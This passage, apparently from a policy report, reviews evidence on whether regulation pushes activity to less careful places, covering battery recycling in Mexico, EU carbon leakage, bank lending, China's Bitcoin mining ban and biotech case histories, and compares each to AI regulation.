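Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly constant from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test puts the turning point between May and August 2009, within months of the new standard. Trends in used battery exports to the rest of the world, mainly Canada, and in exports of other metal goods do not explain the increase.

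Mexican recycling plants grew at the same time. Their value added (the value of their output minus the cost of materials and other inputs) rose by 62.2% between 2003 and 2008 and by 243.2% between 2008 and 2013. On average, value added in similar Mexican metal industries rose by 77.5% in the first period and fell by 2.2% in the second, so a general boom in metalworking cannot explain the recycling plants' growth.

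To measure the harm, Tanaka and colleagues compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. They compared births in the same hospital in the same year, because richer and poorer mothers tend to use different hospitals. The main outcome was the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms:

| Births in Mexico | Share of low-weight babies near plants before 2009 | Change near plants relative to slightly farther away | Standard error |
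|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Health hospitals, discharge records | 12.8% | +4.8 points | 1.1 |
| Other public hospitals, birth certificates | 10.0% | +0.2 points | 1.9 |
| Private hospitals, birth certificates | 7.1% | +0.2 points | 1.5 |
| All hospitals, birth certificates | 9.5% | +2.0 points | 0.8 |

The harm fell almost entirely on mothers in Ministry of Health hospitals, who are poorer on average. Their babies were also 38.5 grams lighter, with a standard error of 16.3 grams. The problem appeared in 2009, with no obvious trend in the years before. These effects are large compared with most estimates of how pollution affects babies. Tanaka and colleagues attribute their size to the toxicity of lead, the amount these plants emit and the vulnerability of the mothers.

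The evidence that the American standard moved work to Mexico is strong, because the timing fits at every stage and each stage has its own comparison group. The evidence that the Mexican plants were less careful is more indirect. Hardly anyone measured lead in the air outside Mexico City, so the amount of lead the plants released per battery is unknown. The harm could have grown only because they processed more batteries. Mexico's legal limit was ten times looser, so the plants were probably also dirtier, but the study cannot separate the effect of dirtier processing from that of higher volume.

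The study also cannot show whether the American standard did more harm than good, because Tanaka and colleagues did not estimate the health benefits in the United States. Earlier research suggests that those benefits were small, but it did not look specifically at lead in the air, and the Americans living near these plants were fairly poor too. It also gives no leakage rate, because no source records how many tonnes of lead the Mexican plants produced each year. The study does establish that a rule can protect people in one country while injuring people in another, which is enough reason for anyone who cares about both to take displacement seriously.

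After several reports and newspaper articles about the dangers of battery recycling, Mexico proposed a rule on emissions from the plants in April 2014, which took effect in January 2015. The gap between the two countries' rules therefore lasted six years before it began to narrow.

### Carbon leakage in forecasts and in practice

The EU Emissions Trading System requires power stations and many factories to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments limit the total number of permits, and firms can buy and sell them. The scheme began in 2005 and covers about 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. It makes goods such as steel and cement more expensive to produce in Europe, so critics feared from the start that production would move to countries without a carbon price, a shift known as carbon leakage.

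Before there was much evidence, economists forecast leakage with computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how prices and production across a whole economy respond to a policy. Their forecasts for the emission cuts that rich countries promised under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol ranged from below zero to 100%. The results depend heavily on assumptions, such as how easily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods. Leakage can be negative because a policy can also reduce emissions abroad, for example if a European rule leads a company to develop a cleaner process that it then uses everywhere.

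Most studies of what actually happened have found little leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for it in trade. If the scheme had moved production abroad, Europe would have imported more of the goods whose European producers faced high carbon costs. They tried four measures of how strict the scheme was for each industry, measured trade by both the value of the goods and the carbon emitted in making them, and found no evidence of leakage.

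In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage within multinationals instead. Leakage should be easiest to find there, because a company with factories in several countries can shift production without building a new one. They used emissions that 1,122 companies reported by region between 2007 and 2014 to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects such data for investors. The EU scheme covered 261 of these companies.

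If those companies had moved production, Europe's share of their emissions would have fallen faster than it did at the other companies. Among firms with emissions both inside and outside Europe, the difference was less than a tenth of a percentage point a year and not statistically significant. The result was similar for industries the European Commission considered most at risk. Firms that operated in countries with weak climate policies did not shift significantly more than others. Using the margin of error, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculate that leakage accounted for at most 14.4% of the regulated firms' emission cuts.

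Leakage as a share of the cuts that the scheme caused could be higher than this ceiling, which is a share of all the cuts that the regulated firms made in Europe, whether or not the scheme caused them. The direct estimates in tonnes are also imprecise. Compared with other firms, the average regulated firm cut its European emissions by about 0.5 million tonnes a year, or 8.7%, while its emissions elsewhere rose by about 0.1 million tonnes. The rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the data are also consistent with a rise nearly as large as the European cut. A study of movement within firms also cannot detect customers switching to a foreign rival, though Naegele and Zaklan's work on trade helps to fill that gap.

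Other studies that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues review found some movement. Countries that made commitments under the Kyoto Protocol exported less afterwards, and the carbon embodied in their imports from other countries rose by 8%. Italian firms under the EU scheme slightly increased their number of foreign subsidiaries, and production in those subsidiaries rose by more. The scheme also led German multinationals to invest abroad, but the effect was mainly in a small group that relied less on heavy equipment and so could move more easily. Investment may respond before emissions do, since a company usually keeps an existing plant running and builds the next one elsewhere, so a study that ends in 2014 could miss much of the movement.

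### Why so little carbon leaked

Cheap permits are the simplest explanation for the low leakage. The price fell from €24 a tonne in 2008 to €4 in 2013. *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, an early version of Naegele and Zaklan's study, puts the cost of carbon at between 0.1% and 50% of a product's price. For goods near the bottom of that range, the cost is smaller than ordinary changes in wages, fuel prices or exchange rates, and would not justify moving a factory. But some goods had much higher costs, and Naegele and Zaklan found no link between carbon costs and imports across the range.

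Many firms also received most of their permits free. Suppose a cement plant emits 100,000 tonnes a year, a permit for one tonne costs €20, and the government gives the plant 80,000 permits. The plant pays €400,000 a year instead of €2 million. It still has the full incentive to cut emissions, because every tonne it avoids saves €20 or leaves it with a permit to sell. If it loses its free permits when it closes, it would also give up permits worth €1.6 million a year by moving abroad. The scheme can therefore encourage the plant to pollute less while removing most of its reason to leave.

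The drawback is that almost every industry can say it might leave. The EU gave free permits to sectors with high carbon costs, a lot of foreign trade, or both. By the end of 2009, it was clear that 60% of the sectors assessed, accounting for 95% of emissions, would qualify, according to CE Delft (2021), a Dutch research consultancy. Fear of leakage therefore influenced the policy far more than observed leakage could justify, though the free permits may be one reason economists observed so little. In the scheme's fourth phase, free permits still depended on a sector's leakage risk (Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis, *A positive trade-off*, 2024).

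Since 2018 permits have become much more expensive and free ones scarcer, so the results from 2007 to 2014 may not hold for today's scheme. In a theoretical model, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues show how a higher price could either reduce leakage or increase it. At a low price, firms may shift a little production abroad but find it unprofitable to invest in cleaner technology. At a higher price they invest, and if they use the new technology in all their factories, emissions fall abroad too. At a very high price, so little production remains in Europe that the investment is no longer profitable, and leakage returns. A moderate rule could therefore cause less displacement than either a weak or a severe one.

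The EU has started to replace free permits with a charge at the border, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. From 2023, importers in six carbon-intensive sectors had to report the emissions from making their goods. Since 2026 they have also had to buy certificates to cover those emissions. A steelmaker that moves to a country without a carbon price still pays for its emissions when it sells steel in Europe, so moving saves it much less. In effect, the charge extends the carbon price from goods made in Europe to goods sold there, much like a market-access rule for AI models.

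The charge does not protect European exporters, who still compete with untaxed rivals in the rest of the world. Importers may also be able to avoid it by buying finished machinery instead of the steel used to make it. The EU plans to extend the charge to all the sectors in its permit scheme by 2030. The charge is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

### Bank lending outside the rule

Banking offers the clearest estimate of a leakage rate. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Capital costs a bank more than borrowed money, so a higher requirement gives the bank a reason to lend less. Its customers may then borrow from a lender with a lower requirement.

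*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) studies Britain from 1998 to 2007, when the Financial Services Authority set a separate capital requirement for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23% of its risk-weighted assets. These requirements applied to British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, and averaged 11%. Foreign banks' branches in Britain followed the rules of their home countries, which typically required 8%. A British company could therefore borrow from either kind of lender without leaving the country.

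When the requirement rose by one percentage point, a regulated bank's lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. Aiyar and colleagues think it unlikely that bad loans caused both the higher requirements and the cuts in lending. The regulator mostly based its decisions on how a bank was organised and run, and losses on loans explained only about 1% of the changes in requirements.

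The response of foreign branches is harder to measure, because a recession would reduce lending by both groups. Aiyar and colleagues isolated the part of the fall in regulated banks' lending that came from changes in capital requirements, and compared it with foreign branches' lending to the same industries. For every 1% that the rule took off lending growth at regulated banks, foreign branches added about 3%. The estimates range from 2.7% to 3.3%, depending on which other factors they controlled for, and all are statistically significant.

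The branches' 3% response replaced only about a third of the lending that regulated banks withdrew, because branches were much smaller. The average regulated bank lent £9.5 billion a quarter and the average branch £0.63 billion, but there were 173 branches and only 104 regulated banks. Multiplying the 3% response by the ratio of average sizes and the ratio of numbers gives this leakage rate. Aiyar and colleagues call it a lower bound, since companies could also borrow directly from abroad or sell bonds. They do not give a margin of error for the rate itself.

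A rate of one third is substantial, but two thirds of the reduction remained. If the rule had not made the remaining loans any safer, foreign branches would have had to be three times as risky as the regulated banks to cancel the benefit. The study does not measure how risky the branches were. They held less capital, but their home governments still supervised them, so they were quite unlike a lender with no rules.

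Under the international Basel III agreement, when one country raises a certain kind of capital requirement during a lending boom, other countries apply the same increase to their own banks' lending there. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, conclude that such cooperation is necessary to prevent arbitrage through foreign branches. Countries can still have different rules, as long as each government helps to enforce the rules of the country where the borrower is.

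Other research suggests that the British case is not unusual. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012), by Houston, Lin and Ma, compared bank flows between many countries and found that banks moved funds towards countries with lighter regulation. Comparing countries gives weaker evidence of causation than studying a series of rule changes within one country, but the pattern is what we would expect if the displacement claim were true.

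Lending can also avoid a rule without leaving the country. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues studied American home loans in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018). Shadow banks are lenders that do not take deposits and so avoid much of the regulation that applies to banks. After the financial crisis, they gained the most market share in places where regulation burdened traditional banks most. Buchak and colleagues attribute more of this growth to regulation than to the shadow banks' better technology. The equivalent in AI would be work moving from large laboratories to smaller domestic companies below a legal threshold, which is easy to overlook in a debate about China.

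### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, argued in the 1990s that environmental rules can make companies more competitive. Pollution is often a sign of waste, so a company that has to reduce it may find a cheaper way to work. If the savings exceed the cost of complying, the rule gives the company no reason to leave. A rule might even attract business if customers abroad come to want the cleaner product. The weak form of this Porter hypothesis is that rules lead to innovation, and the strong form is that the innovation saves companies more than the rules cost them.

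The weak form has good support, but the strong form has much less. In a 2017 review, Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that environmental rules do encourage clean innovation, but that the benefits to the regulated companies do not generally outweigh the costs. They also found that the rules did little harm to trade, employment and investment compared with other influences on where companies produce. Rules usually do impose a cost, as opponents say, but it is seldom large enough to determine where an industry locates.

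The EU carbon scheme fits this pattern. One study of French manufacturers, cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, found that regulated firms cut emissions by 8% to 12% without reducing employment or value added. This suggests that compliance cost them little, but not that the scheme made them more competitive. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also write that regulated multinationals reduced emissions outside Europe, which would be an example of cleaner methods spreading, but their own estimates show small increases that could easily be due to chance.

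Battery recycling is a clear counterexample to the strong form. American plants could have met the new lead limit with filters and enclosed buildings, but many owners evidently did not find that worthwhile.

For AI, the hypothesis is most plausible where safety and quality overlap. A company that must test whether its model follows instructions reliably may end up with a better product. But customers pay little for protection against theft of the model or for its refusal to help make a biological weapon, because most of the benefit goes to other people. A rule could still help if it led regulated companies to develop cheaper tests or safeguards that others then copied. This would make developers outside the rule more careful, which matters for total risk even if the regulated companies earn nothing from it.

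### What predicts displacement, and how AI compares

The evidence that displacement is greater where compliance costs more is surprisingly weak. Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate that meeting the new lead standard would cost 14 American recycling plants a combined $9.6 million a year. Spread over roughly a million tonnes of lead, that is about $10 a tonne, when lead sold for around $2,000. The average hides higher costs at older plants, and even a small cost can matter to recyclers because they depend on the margin between the price of old batteries and the price of lead. Still, half a percent of the sale price seems too little to move an industry.

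Extra capital also adds little to the cost of each loan. If shareholders' money costs a bank eight percentage points a year more than borrowed money, raising the capital requirement by one percentage point adds about 8 pence a year to the cost of a £100 loan. Yet regulated banks cut lending sharply, and foreign branches offset about a third of the reduction by lending more.

| | Cost of complying | Ease of moving | Can outsiders sell into the regulated market? | Displacement found |
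|---|---|---|---|---|
| US battery recycling | About 0.5% of the price of lead on average | Easy: batteries and lead are simple to ship, and Mexico already had plants | Yes | Exports to Mexico quadrupled; leakage rate unknown |
| European industry under carbon permits | 0.1% to 50% of the product's price, less with free permits | Hard: factories are expensive to replace | Yes, with no carbon charge before 2026 | None detected by Naegele and Zaklan or by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues |
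| British business lending | Small for each loan | Very easy: foreign branches already served the same industries | Yes | About one third, according to Aiyar and colleagues |

Ease of substitution explains these results better than cost does. Work moved where someone outside the rule already had the equipment and could serve the same customers, but mostly stayed where moving meant abandoning an expensive plant. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research finding that industries with high pollution-control costs tend to be the hardest to move, and suggest that battery recycling is an unusual exception. This explanation is tentative because there are only three cases, but it also fits the German firms, among which the scheme mainly affected those with little heavy equipment.

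Using an AI model is like borrowing from a bank in that customers can switch to a foreign supplier in minutes and the product crosses borders at almost no cost. Supply outside the rules may even be easier to expand in AI than in banking, because a foreign branch needs more funds to make more loans, while anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs only computing power to run it.

A loan from one bank is much like a loan from another, but a weaker AI model is not a full substitute for a stronger one. The difference may not matter for routine work, but customers may find no equivalent from developers outside the rule for the tasks that worry safety regulators most, which only the best models can perform.

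Training a frontier model, like making steel, is hard to move to another country, because it takes enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and specialists whom few companies employ. Companies can still move some of this work by renting computing power abroad, and Bitcoin miners moved whole warehouses of machines after China banned mining in 2021. But a country without a frontier laboratory cannot acquire one just by having lighter rules, whereas Mexico already had recycling plants when American batteries began to arrive.

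Safety rules for AI also impose a different kind of cost from pollution and banking rules. A steelmaker's spending on carbon permits rises with every tonne it produces, and a bank's capital requirement rises with every loan. A company tests an AI model mostly once, however many people then use it, so the cost per user is small for a large developer and much greater for a small one. This fixed cost mainly affects whether a company enters a market at all, so withheld products are a bigger concern in small markets than in large ones. Delay may harm a developer more than the expense of testing, because a model that is the best in the world in March may not be by June, and none of the pollution or banking rules had quite that effect.

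The lead standard applied only to air in the United States, so the battery study is a better guide to rules based on where AI is developed than to market-access rules such as the EU AI Act. The carbon border charge is the best comparison for market-access rules, but it is too new to have produced much evidence.

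## Case histories of restricted technologies

Governments have also restricted laboratory research and computing, which are closer to AI than steelworks and bank loans are. Both sides of the AI debate cite such cases, but the record overrepresents companies that left. Newspapers report departures and lobbyists cite them for years, while companies that comply with a new rule and stay rarely make the news. Even a long list of departures therefore cannot show how often rules cause companies to leave.

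Most cases lack a comparison group, so it is unclear whether a laboratory that moved after a rule would have moved anyway. Researchers have found reasonable comparison groups for China's ban on Bitcoin mining and for American limits on stem cell funding. The other cases below mainly show how a move can happen.

### Bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to guess a number, and the first to guess it earns new bitcoins and fees. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) estimates that about 2.9 million of these machines used roughly 13 gigawatts of electricity in May 2021. Large miners keep the machines in warehouses that resemble data centres, so Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for moving AI work.

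On 21 May 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining. Four provinces hosted about 90% of the Chinese industry, and by 18 June all four had acted against it, ostensibly to cut carbon emissions and free up electricity. By early July, the computing power of the whole Bitcoin network had fallen by 45%. Location data had placed almost exactly that share in China before the ban, so most Chinese miners did switch off.

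The location data come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which locates miners in certain large pools by their internet addresses. The table combines figures from its *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* and its later update *Bitcoin mining* (2022) with an industry estimate from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

| Share of world Bitcoin mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
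|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% reported | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | About 2% |

The ban did not start this move. China's share had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019, while the American share had quadrupled. But the ban does seem to have sped it up. American computing power grew by about 2 exahashes a second each month in the first half of 2021, and by more than 6 a month between June 2021 and January 2022. (An exahash is a billion billion guesses.)

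Bitcoin's design makes replacing lost mining capacity unusually quick. The software adjusts the difficulty of mining so that some miner earns new bitcoins about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. When Chinese miners shut down, miners elsewhere therefore earned more bitcoins for the same electricity. A ban on training AI models might send foreign developers some extra customers, but it would not automatically increase what they earn for the same work.

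Mining also returned to China. The reported Chinese share jumped from zero in August 2021 to 22% in September, too fast for miners to have found or built that many hidden sites. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many had kept mining in secret, using foreign internet connections to hide their location until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. Some probably did, but most seem to have stopped for at least a few weeks, since the whole network's output fell by 45% and hidden machines would still have counted toward it.

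By late 2025, China was back in third place with 14% of world mining, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025). Its share has slipped since then, but Philpot puts Chinese computing power at about 115 exahashes a second in 2026. Before the ban it was roughly 70, assuming China had 44% of a network of 160. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so Chinese miners may still use less power than before the ban. Even so, a government with tight control over its internet and electricity companies has failed to end a kind of computing it banned five years ago.

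The best estimate of the leakage rate is in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (2026), by George, Han and Salvo. They compared electricity use before and after the ban in the four Chinese mining provinces and the five main American mining states, using each country's other provinces or states as controls. Monthly use fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each Chinese mining province and rose by 419 in each American mining state. In total, it fell by 6,768 in the Chinese provinces and rose by 2,095 in the American states, a leakage rate of 31%. For electricity from fossil fuels, the rate was 37%.

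Trade records support the view that the ban caused the American increase. Chinese exports of mining equipment to the other main mining countries rose by 30% relative to similar products, mostly because of sales to the United States. The exact rate is less certain. When George and colleagues analysed each country separately, they found a Chinese loss of 4,679 gigawatt-hours and an American gain of 2,078, which would make the rate 44%. They found no significant rise in electricity use in the other mining countries, but both rates leave out Kazakhstan, whose share of mining more than doubled within months, so the worldwide rate may well be higher.

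The Bitcoin network's total computing power had almost recovered from the ban by late December 2021, but this doesn't show that all the banned mining moved elsewhere. Mining was growing quickly anyway, and without the ban the total would presumably have been higher.

In this case, the less careful actors are miners who use dirtier electricity. De Vries and colleagues matched the location data with the average electricity mix in each place. They estimate that the renewable share of Bitcoin's electricity fell from 41.6% in 2020 to 25.1% in August 2021, and that the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour rose by about 17%, from 478 to 558 grams. Chinese miners used to move to Sichuan and Yunnan each rainy season for the hydropower. After the ban, many mined in Kazakhstan, whose coal plants emit more than China's. De Vries and colleagues say only that Bitcoin's electricity "may" have become dirtier,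 partly because their location data covered just 44% of mining. Hidden Chinese miners also probably appeared in the August 2021 data as miners in other countries.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance took this research to suggest that the ban had made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse. But after the miners left Sichuan and Yunnan, other Chinese customers could use the hydropower from those provinces. George and colleagues found that fossil fuel generation fell even in Yunnan, where more than 80% of electricity is renewable. Two huge dams that opened in Sichuan and Yunnan at about the same time could explain part of the fall in Yunnan, but not the falls in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, where hydropower capacity barely changed.

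In the American mining states, old coal plants ran for 1.8 hours a day longer after the ban, while similar plants in other states were winding down. Monthly generation from fossil fuels across both countries still fell by a net 3,554 gigawatt-hours. Mining probably became dirtier per unit, but the ban seems to have reduced total emissions in its first two years because well under half the activity moved.

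Kazakhstan was a haven for miners only briefly. Repeated power cuts in late 2021 forced them to suspend work, and the government then raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered operators. By mid-2026 the country had dropped out of the top ten mining countries.

AI data centres would be harder to move than cryptocurrency mining operations. George and colleagues point out that miners often keep their machines in modular containers that they can relocate quickly, whereas AI depends on advanced cooling and fibre-optic connections.

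But AI chips have many uses. When the cryptocurrency Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, its miners switched their general-purpose graphics chips to other currencies, which offset about 30% of the reduction almost immediately. A rule against one use of AI chips could similarly shift them to another.

### Embryonic stem cells in the United States

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists obtain them by destroying human embryos. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money if they kept this work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. The limits lasted until March 2009.

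Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect on American output. They counted the American and foreign papers that cited 16 important papers from before the policy. Their benchmark was research on RNA interference, another breakthrough in cell biology that American scientists had pioneered in 1998 and that the policy did not affect. Relative to this benchmark, American stem cell output was about 59% lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

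Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. Rich universities could replace the federal money. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners were also less affected.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect. American scientists contributed to 34% of the papers, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two studies are compatible because scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after the first major one in 1998, so an early slump hardly affects the total for the whole decade.

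The policy did change where Americans worked and with whom. Some states began to fund the research themselves, and it became concentrated in those states, especially California and Massachusetts. Nearly 30% of American papers had foreign co-authors. American stem cell scientists worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in countries with strict ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields that Vakili and colleagues examined. People in the field in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them an opening.

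Whether the new sites were less careful depends on the purpose of the rule. Bush objected to destroying embryos, and a foreign laboratory that created new cell lines destroyed them. But Britain required a licence for every project on human embryos, a stricter rule than any American federal law imposed on privately funded scientists. South Korea, another country with flexible rules, had the field's worst scandal. Hwang Woo-suk, the country's most famous stem cell researcher, fabricated his main results and used eggs from junior members of his own team. Nothing suggests that American policy caused his misconduct.

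Because Bush limited funding but banned nothing, the case is a poor guide to what a binding law would do. Countries with tighter restrictions are more relevant. Vakili and colleagues identified ten, including Germany, Italy and Japan. From 1999 to 2010, these countries produced 11% of the world's research on human embryonic stem cells, but 28% of its research on other stem cells. This comparison is weak evidence of cause, since public opinion may have discouraged the research as much as the law did. Still, the gap is far larger than any that Vakili and colleagues found in the United States.

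### A mitochondrial replacement birth

In April 2016, a Jordanian woman gave birth to the first baby conceived through spindle transfer, in which doctors move the mother's chromosomes into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. The woman and her husband had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, which faulty mitochondria can cause. Their doctor, John Zhang, ran a fertility clinic in New York with a branch in Mexico. When the news broke that September, a team member said they had gone to Mexico because it had "no rules".

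Much less of the work had moved abroad than this suggested. According to a correction to *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, 2017), the team later revealed that it had manipulated the eggs in New York. The team then shipped a frozen embryo to Guadalajara and transferred it to the mother there. She returned to New York for the birth. The transfer was the only step that took place abroad, but it was enough to make the whole project look Mexican.

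Congress first barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for such treatment in December 2015, when the woman was already pregnant. That complicates the usual view that American law was to blame for the decision to go abroad. Before the ban, a clinic could have asked the agency for permission to run a trial, though it might have waited years for an answer.

The team was less careful than it would have been in a regulated trial. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a comparison of national rules on reproductive technology, reports that the clinic's ethics board in Mexico approved the procedure but that no American board approved the work in New York. The clinic planned to follow the child's health until he was 18. He was healthy at seven months, but his parents then declined further tests of his mitochondria unless the tests would benefit him, and little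 has been reported since. Mexico did have some rules, and according to *The need for regulation in the practice of human assisted reproduction*, Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano argued, on the facts then available, that the team had broken a Mexican health regulation.

Britain had meanwhile legalised the technology under a licensing system. *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science* explains that a clinic needs one licence for itself and another for each patient. In July 2025, nine years after Zhang's case, doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. The careful route was slow, but it produced a series of cases that other doctors could learn from. *Mitochondrial replacement by genome transfer in human oocytes* records that a clinic in Ukraine put the technique to a new use, treating infertility where there was no mitochondrial disease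 to prevent.

### Recombinant DNA in the 1970s

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, and in 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that set a level of containment for each kind of experiment. The guidelines applied to researchers it funded, but private companies could ignore them.

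Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), went further. In July 1976, its council halted the riskier experiments while a board of local residents questioned scientists about the dangers. In February 1977, the city passed an ordinance that let the work resume under the federal guidelines and extra local safeguards.

The pause did displace some work. Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a young researcher at Harvard, moved to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State to continue her experiments. She came back once the city allowed such work again and joined Walter Gilbert's team, which wanted to make bacteria produce insulin. In 1978, the team reported that its bacteria had made rat insulin.

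Human insulin was harder to work on because the federal guidelines required the highest level of containment for human genes, and Harvard had no laboratory at that level. In September 1978, Gilbert's team took the work to Porton Down, a British government centre that handled dangerous microbes. The rule pushed the research abroad, but to a more careful site, because it applied to the researchers wherever they went.

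The trip failed because rat DNA had contaminated the team's samples, and the team had cloned the rat gene again. In the same month, the Californian company Genentech announced that it and its partners had made human insulin. They had built the gene chemically, and the strictest containment rules did not cover artificial genes. The guidelines thus slowed a university team while a company not bound by them made human insulin first, much as the displacement claim would predict. But Genentech's method might have succeeded first anyway, and nobody has linked its work to any accident. From January 1979, the government relaxed the guidelines as fears about the research faded.

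Cambridge kept the industry. It extended its ordinance to companies in 1981. Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, opened laboratories there soon afterwards, and the city became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology. Supporters of the ordinance often say that it helped, because companies knew exactly what the city would allow. The presence of Harvard and MIT is a simpler explanation, and there is no equivalent city without an ordinance for comparison. Still, the case shows that an early and binding local rule need not drive an industry away from the people and institutions it depends on.

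### BASF and genetically modified crops

In January 2012, the chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to North Carolina. It also planned to cut about 140 jobs in Europe and to stop developing crops meant only for European farmers. The company blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians. It had waited more than thirteen years for the European Union to approve its Amflora potato, which produces starch for industry, before receiving permission in 2010.

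BASF had reason to leave because slow approvals and public hostility had left it with almost no European market for modified crops, while farmers in North and South America were planting them on a huge scale. A market-access rule can therefore push development abroad if it helps to make the home market too small to matter, even though moving a laboratory does not help a company avoid the rule. BASF still kept some of its research in Ghent and Berlin.

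It is impossible to say how much regulation contributed to BASF's move to the United States, because many Europeans would have refused modified crops under any rules. There is also little sign that the new site was less careful in any way that caused harm. American agencies approved modified crops faster than European ones did, but BASF kept using the same methods.

### Rules that spread

California began to regulate car exhaust before the federal government did. When Congress set national standards, it let California keep stricter ones, and from 1977 it let other states adopt them too. California's rules covered cars sold in the state, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rules by building cars in Ohio or Japan, and no large manufacturer wanted to give up so many customers. In 1990, Congress tightened the national standards, modeling them on California's.

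In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel argued that a large, rich market with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere, partly because companies that already meet the rules gain when their rivals must meet them too. He called this the California effect. German carmakers already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in America, so they had less to fear from strict European standards than French and Italian firms that made small cars mainly for Europe. The Brussels effect is the same idea applied to the EU.

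Collections of such successes have the same bias as collections of departures, because a strict rule that nobody copied rarely gets a name. California also needed federal permission for its vehicle rules, and in June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that cancelled it for several of the newer ones.

In shipping, governments found an answer to regulatory arbitrage after the practice had become normal. A ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and in the twentieth century many owners registered their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, which offered low taxes and light supervision. Critics call such registrations flags of convenience. An owner could switch to weaker rules by filing paperwork, without moving the ship, crew or customers.

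In March 1978, the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, under which they inspect foreign ships in their ports. They can hold any ship that falls short of international safety standards until its owner repairs it, whatever its flag. The authorities share their results and inspect ships more often if their flag has a bad record. Shipowners who use a careless registry therefore lose time and money, and some of the largest open registries, including Liberia's, have since earned good ratings. Shipping has become much safer, though better navigation and stronger hulls also contributed.

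Port inspections cover only ships that come into port, much as a market-access rule covers only AI models offered in that market. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers, many with doubtful insurance, have carried Russian oil to buyers in Asia. They avoid European ports and so escape inspection there, yet many sail close to European coasts, where a spill would do as much damage as one from any other ship.

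## What companies said they would do, and what they did

Companies have often warned that AI rules would make them leave. These warnings probably exaggerate how much activity would move, because a company that dislikes a rule gains if lawmakers believe it would leave, whether or not it would. Promises and surveys can understate the movement, because a company that wants to please a regulator may promise to comply and then quietly invest elsewhere, and a survey of firms in Europe misses those that have already left. What companies later do is better evidence, but a company that stays after lawmakers soften a rule may have meant its warning.

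### Surveys of European firms

The best-known survey is appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), published when the EU AI Act was still a draft. The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI, surveyed 113 AI start-ups in the EU and 15 venture capital firms. Among the start-ups, 16% said they were considering either giving up AI development or moving outside the EU.

That is about 18 firms. Even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 23%. It was not random, because appliedAI distributed the survey through national AI associations, and firms worried about the law had more reason to answer. The question also combined giving up AI with moving abroad, and a start-up that gives up AI reduces activity in Europe without moving any of it elsewhere.

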